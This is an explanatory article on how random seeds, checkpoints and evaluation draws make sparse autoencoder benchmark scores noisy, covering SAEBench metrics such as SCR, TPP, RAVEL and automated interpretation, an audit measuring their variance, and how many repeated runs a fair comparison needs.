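# Noise and seed variance in sparse autoencoder benchmarks, and how many random seeds a comparison needs

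## What the benchmarks measure and where randomness enters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sparse combination of learned directions. Interpretability researchers train SAEs to understand what goes on inside the larger network, because its raw activations are hard to read when a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Each direction in a good SAE should stand for one recognisable thing, such as French text or a mention of a profession.

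Researchers choose among SAE designs largely by benchmark scores, but those scores are noisy. Retraining the same design from a different random starting point, or scoring the same SAE on a different random sample of text, changes the score, sometimes by as much as the gap between two designs. How many repetitions a fair comparison needs depends on what the benchmarks measure and which of their steps are random.

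### The autoencoder and its designs

A language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers and updates that vector layer by layer. An SAE works on the vector at one layer, called x here. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that SAE researchers often use as a test bed, x has 2,304 entries. In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it down, an encoder and a decoder act one after the other:

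$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector h is usually much longer than x, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 entries in the SAEs that come with SAEBench, and most of them are zero on any given token. Each entry belongs to one latent. A latent has a row in W_E, which determines when it becomes active, and a column in W_D, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

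$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a constant λ, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers use L0, the average number of latents active on one token, to describe where an SAE falls on this trade-off. Values between 20 and 200 are typical.

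Later designs mostly change how the network reaches sparsity. A ReLU SAE relies on the penalty in the formula above. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the k largest latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the k·B largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero. A Matryoshka SAE, usually built on BatchTopK, adds up reconstruction losses over nested groups of latents (say the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768), so each group has to work as a dictionary on its own.

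None of these training objectives measures what researchers want from an SAE. Researchers don't have a list of the features a language model actually uses, so they can't mark latents right or wrong. When Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) announced the first version of *SAEBench*, they wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is". Good reconstruction at low L0 doesn't guarantee a good SAE, since an infinitely wide SAE could reserve one latent for every possible activation vector and reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, but explain nothing.

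Every score is therefore a proxy, and a lot hangs on the proxies. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit by one of SAEBench's own co-authors, describes how the field moves: somebody changes a penalty or an activation function, reports a small gain on the proxies, and later work builds on whichever version won. (Whether the proxies track quality at all is a separate question, and one that needs SAEs with known right answers.)

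### SAEBench and its metrics

SAEBench is the standard collection of these proxies, with eight metrics by its paper's count. It came with more than 200 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. These SAEs cover seven designs, the five above plus Gated and P-anneal. Karvonen and colleagues wanted each evaluation to finish within an hour or two per SAE, which limited how much data each metric could use.

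Reconstruction is the oldest of them. Mean squared error compares x with x̂ directly. A second measure, loss recovered, swaps x̂ for x inside the language model and checks how well the model still predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H_0 is the loss when zeros replace it. If these losses were 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, respectively, the score would be (2.4 − 10.0)/(2.0 − 10.0), or 0.95.

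Sparse probing tests whether a known concept is captured by a few latents. The benchmark has 35 yes-or-no questions about texts from five datasets, such as whether a biography is a nurse's or whether a document is in French. For each question, it draws 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. It runs the texts through the SAE, averages each latent over the tokens of a text, and picks the k latents whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts. It then trains a logistic regression probe to answer the question from those k averages alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on the test texts, for k of 1, 2 or 5.

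The larger variant, sae-probes, was added to SAEBench after the paper came out. Its 113 tasks come from an earlier probing study, which the software package *SAE Probes Benchmark* turned into a standalone benchmark for SAEs. Its probes also penalize large weights. Cross-validation (repeated trial splits of the training data) sets the strength of that penalty separately each time, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting.

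Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a deliberately spoiled classifier. Take biographies of professors and nurses, keep only male professors and female nurses, and train a probe to tell the professions apart. The probe will lean partly on gender. A second probe, trained to detect gender, helps to rank the latents by how much they contribute to the gender signal. The benchmark sets the top N of those latents to zero and tests the spoiled probe again on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses:

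$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

A_base is the spoiled probe's accuracy before the intervention, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on the profession directly. If the three were 0.60, 0.67 and 0.95, the SAE would close a fifth of the gap between A_base and A_oracle and score 0.2. The benchmark averages scores over eight pairs of classes, four from biographies and four from Amazon reviews. Karvonen and colleagues use N = 20 in their main results, while Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting, so the "SCR scores" in two papers can be different quantities.

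Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes at once. For five professions the benchmark trains five probes, one per profession, and finds the N latents that matter most to each. It zeroes the latents for "dentist", say, and records how far the accuracy of the dentist probe falls and how far the other four fall. The score is the average drop in the matching probe minus the average drop in the rest. With drops of 0.12 and 0.02 it would be 0.10. (The formula as printed in the SAEBench paper has the opposite sign and would give a good SAE a negative score. The published scores are positive and fit the version in words.)

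The automated interpretation benchmark samples 1,000 latents, excluding dead ones that never activate. For each latent, the language model gpt4o-mini receives texts on which the latent is active and writes a short description of it. A judging model then receives the description and 14 new text sequences in shuffled order, ten chosen at random and four chosen because the latent is active on them, and predicts which will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

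RAVEL ("Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models") tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, an edit might aim to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The evaluation encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and trains a binary mask that selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the edited latents and has the model complete its sentences. The cause score is the rate at which the intended attribute changes, the isolation score is the rate at which other attributes stay the same, and the disentangle score is the average of the two.

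Much less is known about noise in the remaining two metrics, absorption and unlearning. Absorption measures a specific fault in which a latent for "starts with S", for example, fails to fire on some S-words because more specific latents fire instead. Unlearning measures how much hazardous biological knowledge can be removed from a model by clamping latents to negative values. Chanin left both out of the audit because absorption diagnoses one failure rather than overall quality, and unlearning requires chat models, while the other metrics use base models.

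### Where chance enters

Training and evaluating an SAE involves at least seven random draws or choices for which an equally reasonable alternative would have changed the published score.

| Source | What varies | Scores it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Starting values of the encoder and decoder | All |
| Data order | Which activations the SAE sees, and in what sequence | All |
| Checkpoint | The moment in training at which somebody saves the SAE | All |
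| Data splits | Which texts serve for training a probe and which for testing it | Sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, RAVEL |
| Probe fitting | Starting values and batch order of the probe or mask | SCR, TPP, RAVEL, to a lesser extent the probing scores |
| Sampling of latents | Which latents receive a description | Automated interpretation |
| Judging language model | The wording of descriptions and the judge's answers | Automated interpretation |

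The initial weights matter because the training loss has many local minima, and gradient descent from different starts can settle in different ones. SAEBench's training code also randomizes the data order. It holds 250,000 activations in a memory buffer, draws batches from them at random and refills the buffer when it is half empty.

A training seed is the random number that fixes these draws, but which ones it fixes depends on the set-up. For the SAEBench suite, Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. The research group EleutherAI did the same in a blog post comparing TopK SAEs, and varied only the initial weights between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also varies only the initial weights. The spread across seeds in such a design excludes variation from reshuffling the data, so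 it probably underestimates the spread for anyone who trains on different data.

The choice of checkpoint is usually arbitrary, though not strictly random. A researcher who stops training at 300 million tokens could just as well have stopped at 270 million, and the score would have been slightly higher or lower.

An evaluation seed fixes the random draws made after training, such as how the data is split. A probe with a long-run accuracy of 80 per cent will score between about 77.5 and 82.5 per cent on most random sets of 1,000 test texts. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation, which is one reason to prefer 113 tasks to 35. Karvonen and colleagues similarly attribute the noise in some of their metrics to the small number of labelled concepts.

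Probe fitting is a less obvious source of randomness. For SCR and TPP, the benchmark trains its probes in batches of 16 texts, and the order of the batches slightly changes the final weights. Those weights help determine which latents rank in the top N and get zeroed. A tiny change in a probe can therefore swap one latent for another, and the accuracy after zeroing may change much more than the probe did.

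Automated interpretation adds two sources of randomness. The first is the choice of latents. A sample of 1,000 covers about 1.5 per cent of an SAE with 65,000 latents, and some samples happen to contain more latents that are easy to describe. The second is the language model, which varies in how it phrases and judges descriptions. To separate the two, Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents in every run, which left only the language model's variation.

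### A score as a sum of effects

It helps to write a single published score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = V + S + C + E$$

V is the variant effect, the average score this design would get over all training seeds, checkpoints and evaluations. A ranking is meant to compare variants by V. S is the training-seed effect, or how much better or worse this training run turned out than the variant's average. C is the checkpoint effect, and E is the evaluation effect. S, C and E each average zero in the long run.

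Suppose variant A has a true average score of 0.720 and variant B has one of 0.710, and each is trained once. Chance variation in A's training run lowers its score by 0.010, variation in its checkpoint raises it by 0.002, and variation in its evaluation lowers it by 0.001, so A scores 0.711. For B, the same three sources add 0.008, subtract 0.001 and add 0.003, so B scores 0.720. The paper's table would show B ahead by 0.009, although A is better by 0.010 on average.

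V covers everything held fixed within a variant, which often includes more than the design it is named after. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues switched to an improved recipe for training them, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They suspect that the earlier result came from a large share of dead latents. Running more seeds would not have revealed the recipe's effect, because every seed would have used the same recipe.

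Noise refers to the size of S, C and E over many repetitions. For example, one SAE scored with five evaluation seeds might score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. The mean is 0.72. The deviations from the mean are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and their squares add up to 0.0010. Dividing this sum by four, one less than the number of scores, gives the variance, 0.00025. (Dividing by five would underestimate the variance, because the mean comes from the same five scores.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.016, in the same units as the score. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, here 2.2 per cent.

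The CV allows comparison between metrics on different scales, but it can make noise look too large or too small. A standard deviation of 0.016 gives a CV of 32 per cent when the mean is 0.05, the sort of score TPP gives when N is small. The same standard deviation gives a CV of only about 2 per cent when the mean is an accuracy of 0.72. On an evenly balanced yes-or-no task, however, that accuracy is only 0.22 above guessing, and the noise is about 7 per cent of that 0.22, which is a fairer measure of its size relative to the informative range. The CV also doesn't show how far apart the variants are, and a metric with very little noise is still useless for ranking if all variants score the same on it.

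Three kinds of spread need separate names. Reseed noise is the standard deviation of E, found by scoring one finished SAE several times. Training-seed noise is the spread among SAEs of one variant trained from different seeds, and checkpoint noise is the movement of a score between saved states of one run. If the effects are independent of each other, their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2$$

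If two variants are equally noisy and each is trained and scored once, the gap between their scores has twice this variance, because their noise is independent. Scoring one SAE a hundred times and averaging the results nearly eliminates the σ_E² part but leaves the σ_S² part unchanged, which only more training runs can reduce.

The plain sum with common variances is a simplification, because some evaluation draws may suit one design better than another and some metrics may be noisier for one design than another. Real experiments also seldom separate all four terms. Chanin, for example, splits the variance of a score into parts for variant, training seed and checkpoint, but not evaluation, so the checkpoint part includes any evaluation noise that differs between checkpoints.

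### What a fixed seed does and does not fix

Karvonen and colleagues set five requirements for their benchmark, one of which was reproducibility: "All metrics must be deterministic and reproducible". In the documentation of the software, *SAE Bench*, the developers provide scripts that repeat the training of their SAEs deterministically and a frozen version of the code with every library pinned. They also advise users to keep the batch size the same for all SAEs they compare, because changing it can slightly alter the results of some steps, such as training a binary mask.

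All this is good practice, and it lets a second laboratory check the first one's calculations, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A pollster who telephones the same thousand people twice in one evening will get nearly the same answer both times, and the margin of error will be as wide as before. Similarly, fixing the evaluation seed holds E in the sum above at one value. That value may be +0.02 or −0.02, and rerunning the code will return the same one every time.

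Using the same seed to evaluate two SAEs can reduce the noise in their comparison. If both are tested on the same texts, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so part of E cancels in the difference between them. How much cancels depends on the metric. Sharing a seed should work reasonably well for data splits, but it hardly helps with the sampling of latents, because latent 4,017 in one SAE has no connection with latent 4,017 in another, and the same seed draws two unrelated samples. Training both SAEs on the same data order also makes the comparison fairer, but strictly the result holds only for that order.

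The SAEBench suite is of little use for estimating training-seed noise because it has only about one training run per setting. It contains "over 200" SAEs, while seven designs, three widths, six target values of L0 and two language models make 252 combinations. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training new designs and baselines at several values of L0 and comparing the whole curves, so that a gain at one point is not mistaken for a general one. A design that comes out ahead at all six values has better evidence in its favor than one that wins at a single value. But the six SAEs on a curve differ in L0 as well as in random variation from training, so the scatter along the curve cannot show how much any one of them would have changed with another seed.

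## Scoring the same autoencoder several times

Reseed noise is the easiest part of the spread to measure, because it only requires scoring an already trained SAE with several evaluation seeds. Chanin measured it for six of the SAEBench evaluations on four public SAEs.

### Five runs on four SAEs

Two of the four SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Both work on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 65,000 latents and the other with about 16,000. The third has 32,000 latents and works on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller OpenAI model. The fourth also has 32,000 latents and works on layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It comes from a similar collection called Llama Scope. Chanin ran the evaluations on each SAE with the same five seeds. RAVEL ran only on the two Gemma SAEs, because SAEBench's version hard-codes the entities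 and prompts for Gemma-2-2B.

Chanin also switched off activation caching. SAEBench normally saves the language model's activations on the benchmark texts to reuse them for the next SAE. With caching on, a second run could reuse the activations saved from the first run's texts even with a different seed, and the scores would agree more closely than they should. The whole study took about 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor and about $30 in fees for the language model that judges explanations.

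The five runs on the wider Gemma SAE gave these results, in order of CV:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
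| RAVEL isolation | 0.736 | 0.018 | 2.5% |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |

The low-noise metrics had little noise on the other SAEs too. The standard deviation of sae-probes was at most 0.003 on each of the four SAEs, and that of automated interpretation was 0.003 or 0.004. The standard deviations of SCR and TPP varied much more from one SAE to the next.

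### Where the noise comes from

Chanin attributes the low noise of sae-probes to its cross-validated probes and its 113 datasets, compared with five for ordinary sparse probing. The dataset counts overstate the difference a little, since those five datasets supply 35 separate tasks. If only the number of tasks mattered, going from 35 to 113 would divide the noise by the square root of 113/35, about 1.8. This is roughly the difference at k = 5, where the standard deviations are 0.003 for ordinary sparse probing and 0.002 for sae-probes. At k = 1 they are 0.009 and 0.001, a much larger difference than the number of tasks would explain.

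The choice of test texts can't explain the extra noise at k = 1 either. For a probe with an accuracy of 0.72, testing on 1,000 random texts gives a standard deviation of about 0.014. Averaging 35 independent tasks would reduce this to 0.0024, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variance Chanin measured. The choice of latent is a more likely cause. When two latents respond to French text about equally well, a different training sample can change which ranks first, so a one-latent probe gets a different input. A five-latent probe would probably include both. Ordinary probing was noisier at k = 1 on this SAE than on the other three (0.003 to 0.006), perhaps because a wider SAE has more of these near-ties.

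A probing score can be noisy even when it covers a fairly large set of tasks. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Gao and colleagues, who proposed the TopK SAE, called their own probing metric "quite noisy" although it covered 61 datasets.

SCR has only two datasets, which supply eight pairs of classes, and its formula magnifies errors. In the earlier example, the spoiled probe had an accuracy of 0.60 and the oracle probe 0.95, a gap of 0.35. An error of 0.01 in the accuracy after ablation becomes an error of 0.01/0.35, or nearly 0.03, in that pair's score. Averaging eight pairs with independent errors of this size reduces the noise to about 0.01, close to the 0.008 in the table. The error grows much larger when the spoiled probe is already almost as good as the oracle. With a gap of 0.05, the same error of 0.01 changes the pair's score by 0.2.

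One of Chanin's side experiments gives a rough check on the effect of the number of pairs. To save computing time, Chanin scored the narrower Gemma SAE three times on only the four biography pairs. At N = 10 the standard deviation was 0.025, against 0.009 with all eight pairs. Halving the number of pairs should raise it only to about 0.013, but three runs are so few that the remaining difference could be chance. The same experiment used 200 latents instead of 1,000 for automated interpretation, and there the standard deviation rose from 0.003 to 0.010. (Much of the ordinary noise in that metric also seems to come from drawing new latents, since on the wider Gemma SAE it halved when Chanin kept the latents fixed.)

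TPP has a different problem at small N, where its scores are close to zero. Zeroing two latents gave an average score of 0.005 on the wider Gemma SAE, a difference of five texts in a test set of 1,000. At N = 10 the mean was 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.010, or 25 texts give or take ten. The standard deviation rises to 0.022 at N = 100, then falls back to 0.010 at N = 500. Chanin doesn't explain why, but plausibly a few latents account for most of the effect for each profession. With N = 2, the benchmark removes too little for the score to vary much. With N = 50 or 100, whether all the important latents are selected depends on the probe's exact weights, and with N = 500 they nearly always are.

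In RAVEL, the cause and isolation scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but their average, the disentangle score, has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the errors in the two scores were independent, it would be 0.013. The errors must therefore cancel almost exactly, with the isolation score coming out low by about the same amount in runs where the cause score came out high.

This is unsurprising given how the benchmark selects latents. It trains the binary mask for two passes over 7,000 examples, half of which reward a successful change and half the absence of side effects. One seed can produce a mask that copies more latents from Tokyo to Paris, so more of the intended changes succeed but more of the other facts change too. Another seed can produce a mask that copies fewer. The two scores therefore shift in opposite directions between runs, and their average hardly changes.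 On the narrower Gemma SAE the cancellation was weaker (0.008 and 0.011 for the two scores, 0.003 for their average). If a paper reports only the cause score, its results include all of this variation.

### Standard deviations and the gaps between SAEs

TPP at N = 10 has the highest CV in the table mainly because its mean is so small. TPP at N = 500 has the same standard deviation, 0.010, but a CV of only 2.8 per cent. SCR at N = 500 has a standard deviation more than twice as large, but its CV is 6.2 per cent, about a sixth of the CV of TPP at N = 10.

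The reliability of a ranking depends on how large the standard deviation is relative to the gaps between the SAEs' scores. The two Gemma Scope SAEs allow a quick test because they share a design, a language model and a layer. In the table below, the typical standard deviation is the root mean square of the two SAEs' standard deviations.

| Metric | 65k SAE | 16k SAE | Gap | Typical standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
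|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3 to 4 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.756 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 5 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.820 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 5 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.009 | 13 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 1.6 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.9 |
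| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.055 | 0.008 | 7 |

The order is quite different from the order by CV. sae-probes with k = 1 has almost no noise but doesn't separate the two SAEs at all. SCR at N = 10 separates them best, although its CV is more than twenty times as high. TPP at N = 10 is as bad as its CV suggests, because the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 on the scale of the last column even when the SAEs are equally good.

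This doesn't make SCR a better measure of quality. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR and TPP scores fall as Gemma Scope SAEs get wider, so we should expect a large gap between a 16k and a 65k SAE. These two SAEs also differ more than the variants in a typical paper, which change only one penalty or hyperparameter and may produce gaps a small fraction of this size.

The CV is still useful when somebody states a gap as a percentage. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka beat the others by 30 to 40 per cent on SCR. They used N = 20, for which Chanin measured CVs between 2.2 and 3.2 per cent on the four SAEs. Evaluation noise is far too small to produce a lead of that size. (Chanin also converts the standard deviations into a minimum reliable difference for each metric, but that depends on a choice of statistical test.)

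### How precise five runs are

All these standard deviations are themselves estimates from five numbers. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation σ and the estimate s from n runs are related by

$$\frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{\sigma^2} \sim \chi^2_{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Five runs give four degrees of freedom, and 95 per cent of that distribution lies between 0.484 and 11.14. Solving for σ gives an interval from s√(4/11.14) to s√(4/0.484), or from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A reported standard deviation of 0.010 is therefore compatible with a true value between 0.006 and 0.029.

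More runs narrow the interval slowly. With ten runs it spans 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, and with twenty about 0.8 to 1.5 times. Since one SCR evaluation took Chanin 20 to 40 minutes, fifteen further runs on one SAE would have taken five to ten hours on an H100.

SCR at N = 500 shows how much this uncertainty matters:

| SAE | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
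| Gemma-2-2B, 65k latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.013 to 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k latents | 0.302 | 0.037 | 0.022 to 0.106 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k latents | 0.222 | 0.060 | 0.036 to 0.172 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k latents | 0.241 | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.020 |

The first three intervals overlap, so they don't show that the metric is noisier on GPT-2 than on Gemma. But the metric is almost certainly less noisy on the Llama SAE than on at least one of the others. If the true noise were the same on all four SAEs, the largest estimate would be more than about 4.5 times the smallest only 5% of the time. Here the largest is more than eight times the smallest, which is Llama's.

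That assumes normally distributed scores, though, and the GPT-2 figure looks odd. The same SAE had a standard deviation of 0.008 at N = 100, compared with 0.060 at N = 500. One stray run could be responsible, since four runs in close agreement and a fifth 0.13 away would also give 0.060. Occasional stray runs are a fault in a metric too, but a standard deviation describes them badly.

Chanin writes that reseed noise differs by up to about a factor of two between the four SAEs, citing SCR at N = 10 (0.005 on GPT-2 against 0.009 on the narrower Gemma SAE). The paper's tables contain much larger differences for SCR at N = 500 and for TPP, where the noise ranges from 0.003 to 0.015 at N = 10 and varies more than tenfold at N = 20. For probing and automated interpretation, a standard deviation borrowed from another SAE is probably adequate for a rough judgement, but for TPP and for SCR at large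 N, a researcher has to rerun the evaluation on the SAEs being compared.

### Checking against published scores

The SAEBench developers published scores for the narrower Gemma SAE. To check that the audit's pipeline matched the original, Chanin compared nine of these scores with the averages of the five runs, and describes every difference as "well within" the standard deviation from the repeated runs.

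That isn't true for three of the nine. The gap is 0.008 and the standard deviation is 0.003 for automated interpretation, 0.007 and 0.004 for sparse probing at k = 5, and 0.042 and 0.037 for SCR at N = 500.

The conclusion that the pipelines agree probably still holds. If each published score comes from a single run, the gap between it and an average of five runs has a standard deviation √(1 + 1/5), or about 1.1, times that of one run. The gap for automated interpretation is then about 2.4 times its own standard deviation. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs, a gap has to reach 2.8 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Among nine comparisons, one result this close to the threshold isn't very surprising. The result is also only weak evidence that the pipelines match, because the test would miss a real discrepancy of 0.005.

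### Noise between different SAEs

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) made an earlier complaint about noise in SAEBench, using a different kind of evidence. The paper proposes a benchmark on artificial data and gives "substantial noise between runs" in SAEBench as one reason for building it. To support this, it replots SCR, TPP and sparse probing scores from the SAEBench paper for the 16k SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It reports clear trends in some metrics, but too much random noise for fine-grained judgements about designs.

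Each point in that plot is a different SAE, with no repeated runs or standard deviations, so the plot can't show how much of the scatter comes from evaluation noise, luck in training or differences in L0. The five-seed study suggests that evaluation noise accounts for only a modest part of the scatter in some cases. For SCR at N = 20, the 16k Gemma Scope SAE had a mean of 0.363 and a standard deviation of 0.011, so a jump of 0.05 between neighbouring points would need an explanation other than evaluation noise.

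Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that overcoming the noise takes many training seeds per SAE, which is often too expensive for SAEs on language models. Scoring the same SAE repeatedly can't replace those extra training runs, because all five scoring runs use the same trained weights. Repeated scoring is enough to compare two downloadable SAEs, but a claim that one design is better than another also requires knowing how much the score changes when the same design is retrained, which the five-seed study did not measure.

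## Following scores through a training run

A researcher can measure checkpoint noise without retraining by saving an SAE at intervals during training and scoring every saved copy. The scores also show whether each metric rises or falls as training continues. Chanin scored four SAEs this way and found that two of the SAEBench metrics often got worse with more training.

### Four SAEs and 28 checkpoints

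The panel has two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, one of each type with k = 50 and one with k = 100. All four have 32,768 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with the same seed, using 1.5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Chanin deliberately picked designs that differ a lot, because a benchmark that can't distinguish them is unlikely to detect the small changes most papers test.

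Chanin saved each SAE 28 times: before training, at 10, 25 and 50 million tokens, then every 50 million tokens up to 1 billion and every 100 million after that. The analysis leaves out the untrained copy. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, stayed constant for 1.2 billion tokens and then fell steadily to zero.

### The signal-to-noise ratio

Chanin summarises each metric by one number:

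$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the four SAEs' mean scores}}{\text{standard deviation of scores around each SAE's own trend}}$$

Both parts of the ratio use only the checkpoints after the first 100 million tokens. Chanin fits a quadratic curve to each SAE's scores to get the trend. Without this step, steady improvement would count as noise, and a metric whose scores change with training would look worse than one whose scores stay flat. If the four means were 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76, their standard deviation would be 0.026. Dividing that by a scatter of 0.010 around the trends would give a ratio of 2.6.

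The last column below converts the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) into the probability that two SAEs, compared at one checkpoint each, score in the same order as their long-run means. This probability is 1/2 + arctan(SNR)/π if the SAEs' means and the scatter both follow normal distributions.

| Metric | SNR | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | 98% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 to 16 | 5.4 to 6.6 | 94 to 95% |
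| Sparse probing, k = 1 to 10 | 2.8 to 4.2 | 89 to 93% |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5 to 3.9 | 91 to 92% |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0 to 3.9 | 90 to 92% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 | 88% |
| Automated interpretation | 1.8 | 84% |
| SCR, N = 50 to 500 | 1.5 | 81% |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 77 to 82% |
| RAVEL cause | 1.0 | 75% |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.7 | 69% |

If two SAEs are compared at one checkpoint, their order would be right about seven times in ten even on RAVEL isolation. Chanin calls picking a winner this way "roughly a coin flip" for the metrics with a ratio of 2 or less, which is too pessimistic for a comparison of two SAEs. Still, an error rate of 16 per cent for automated interpretation is poor for SAEs this different.

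Reconstruction error comes out ahead partly because the SAEs in the panel have different values of k. An SAE with k = 100 uses twice as many active latents as one with k = 50, so its reconstruction error will almost always be lower, whatever the design. Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL and TPP scores also tend to rise with L0. Some of the signal in the table therefore comes from differences in sparsity, and the ratios would probably be lower if every SAE in the panel had the same k.

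A more serious problem is that each SAE was trained only once, so the differences between the four means, which determine the ratio's numerator, reflect both the designs and luck in training. If all four variants were equally good but training-seed noise were three times the scatter between checkpoints, the ratio would be around 3, and a reader would take it for a clear difference between designs. Chanin argues that one seed broadly suffices because these variants are so far apart. That is easy to accept for reconstruction error, where the ratio is 14, but for metrics with ratios below 4, the claim needs evidence from repeated training runs.

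Signal-to-noise ratios have a better record in language-model evaluation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, checked whether benchmark scores ranked 25 training datasets in the same order for small models as for models with a billion parameters. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise predicted which benchmarks would give the same order at both sizes, explaining about 63 per cent of the variation, though neither quantity was predictive alone. They measure signal by the gap between the best and worst model, so their ratios are not comparable with Chanin's. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using the method to cut down the test suite for an open language model. Some yes-or-no benchmarks were dropped because models kept switching between the more common and the rarer answer from one checkpoint to the next.

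A metric with a high ratio ranks SAEs consistently, but not necessarily correctly. SCR at N = 10 has a high ratio in the table, yet its score fell as training went on for both BatchTopK SAEs.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin fitted a straight line to each SCR and TPP score after the first 100 million tokens. The slopes for the two SAEs with k = 50, in score per billion tokens, depend heavily on N, the number of latents that the benchmark sets to zero:

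| Metric and design | N = 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK | +0.039 | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| TPP, Matryoshka | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| SCR, BatchTopK | −0.040 | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
| SCR, Matryoshka | −0.009 | +0.022 | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.046 | −0.066 |

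TPP rises on all four SAEs when N is 10 or less and falls on all four when N is 50 or more. SCR falls at every N on both BatchTopK SAEs. On the Matryoshka SAEs, SCR falls when N is 50 or more, but not when N is 10.

For the BatchTopK SAE in the table, the fitted TPP line rises by 0.014 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens if N is 10, and falls by 0.067 if N is 50. A researcher would conclude that longer training helped at N = 10 and did harm at N = 50, even though the SAE and the texts are the same. Chanin writes in the introduction that TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains, but at the standard N = 10 it gets better.

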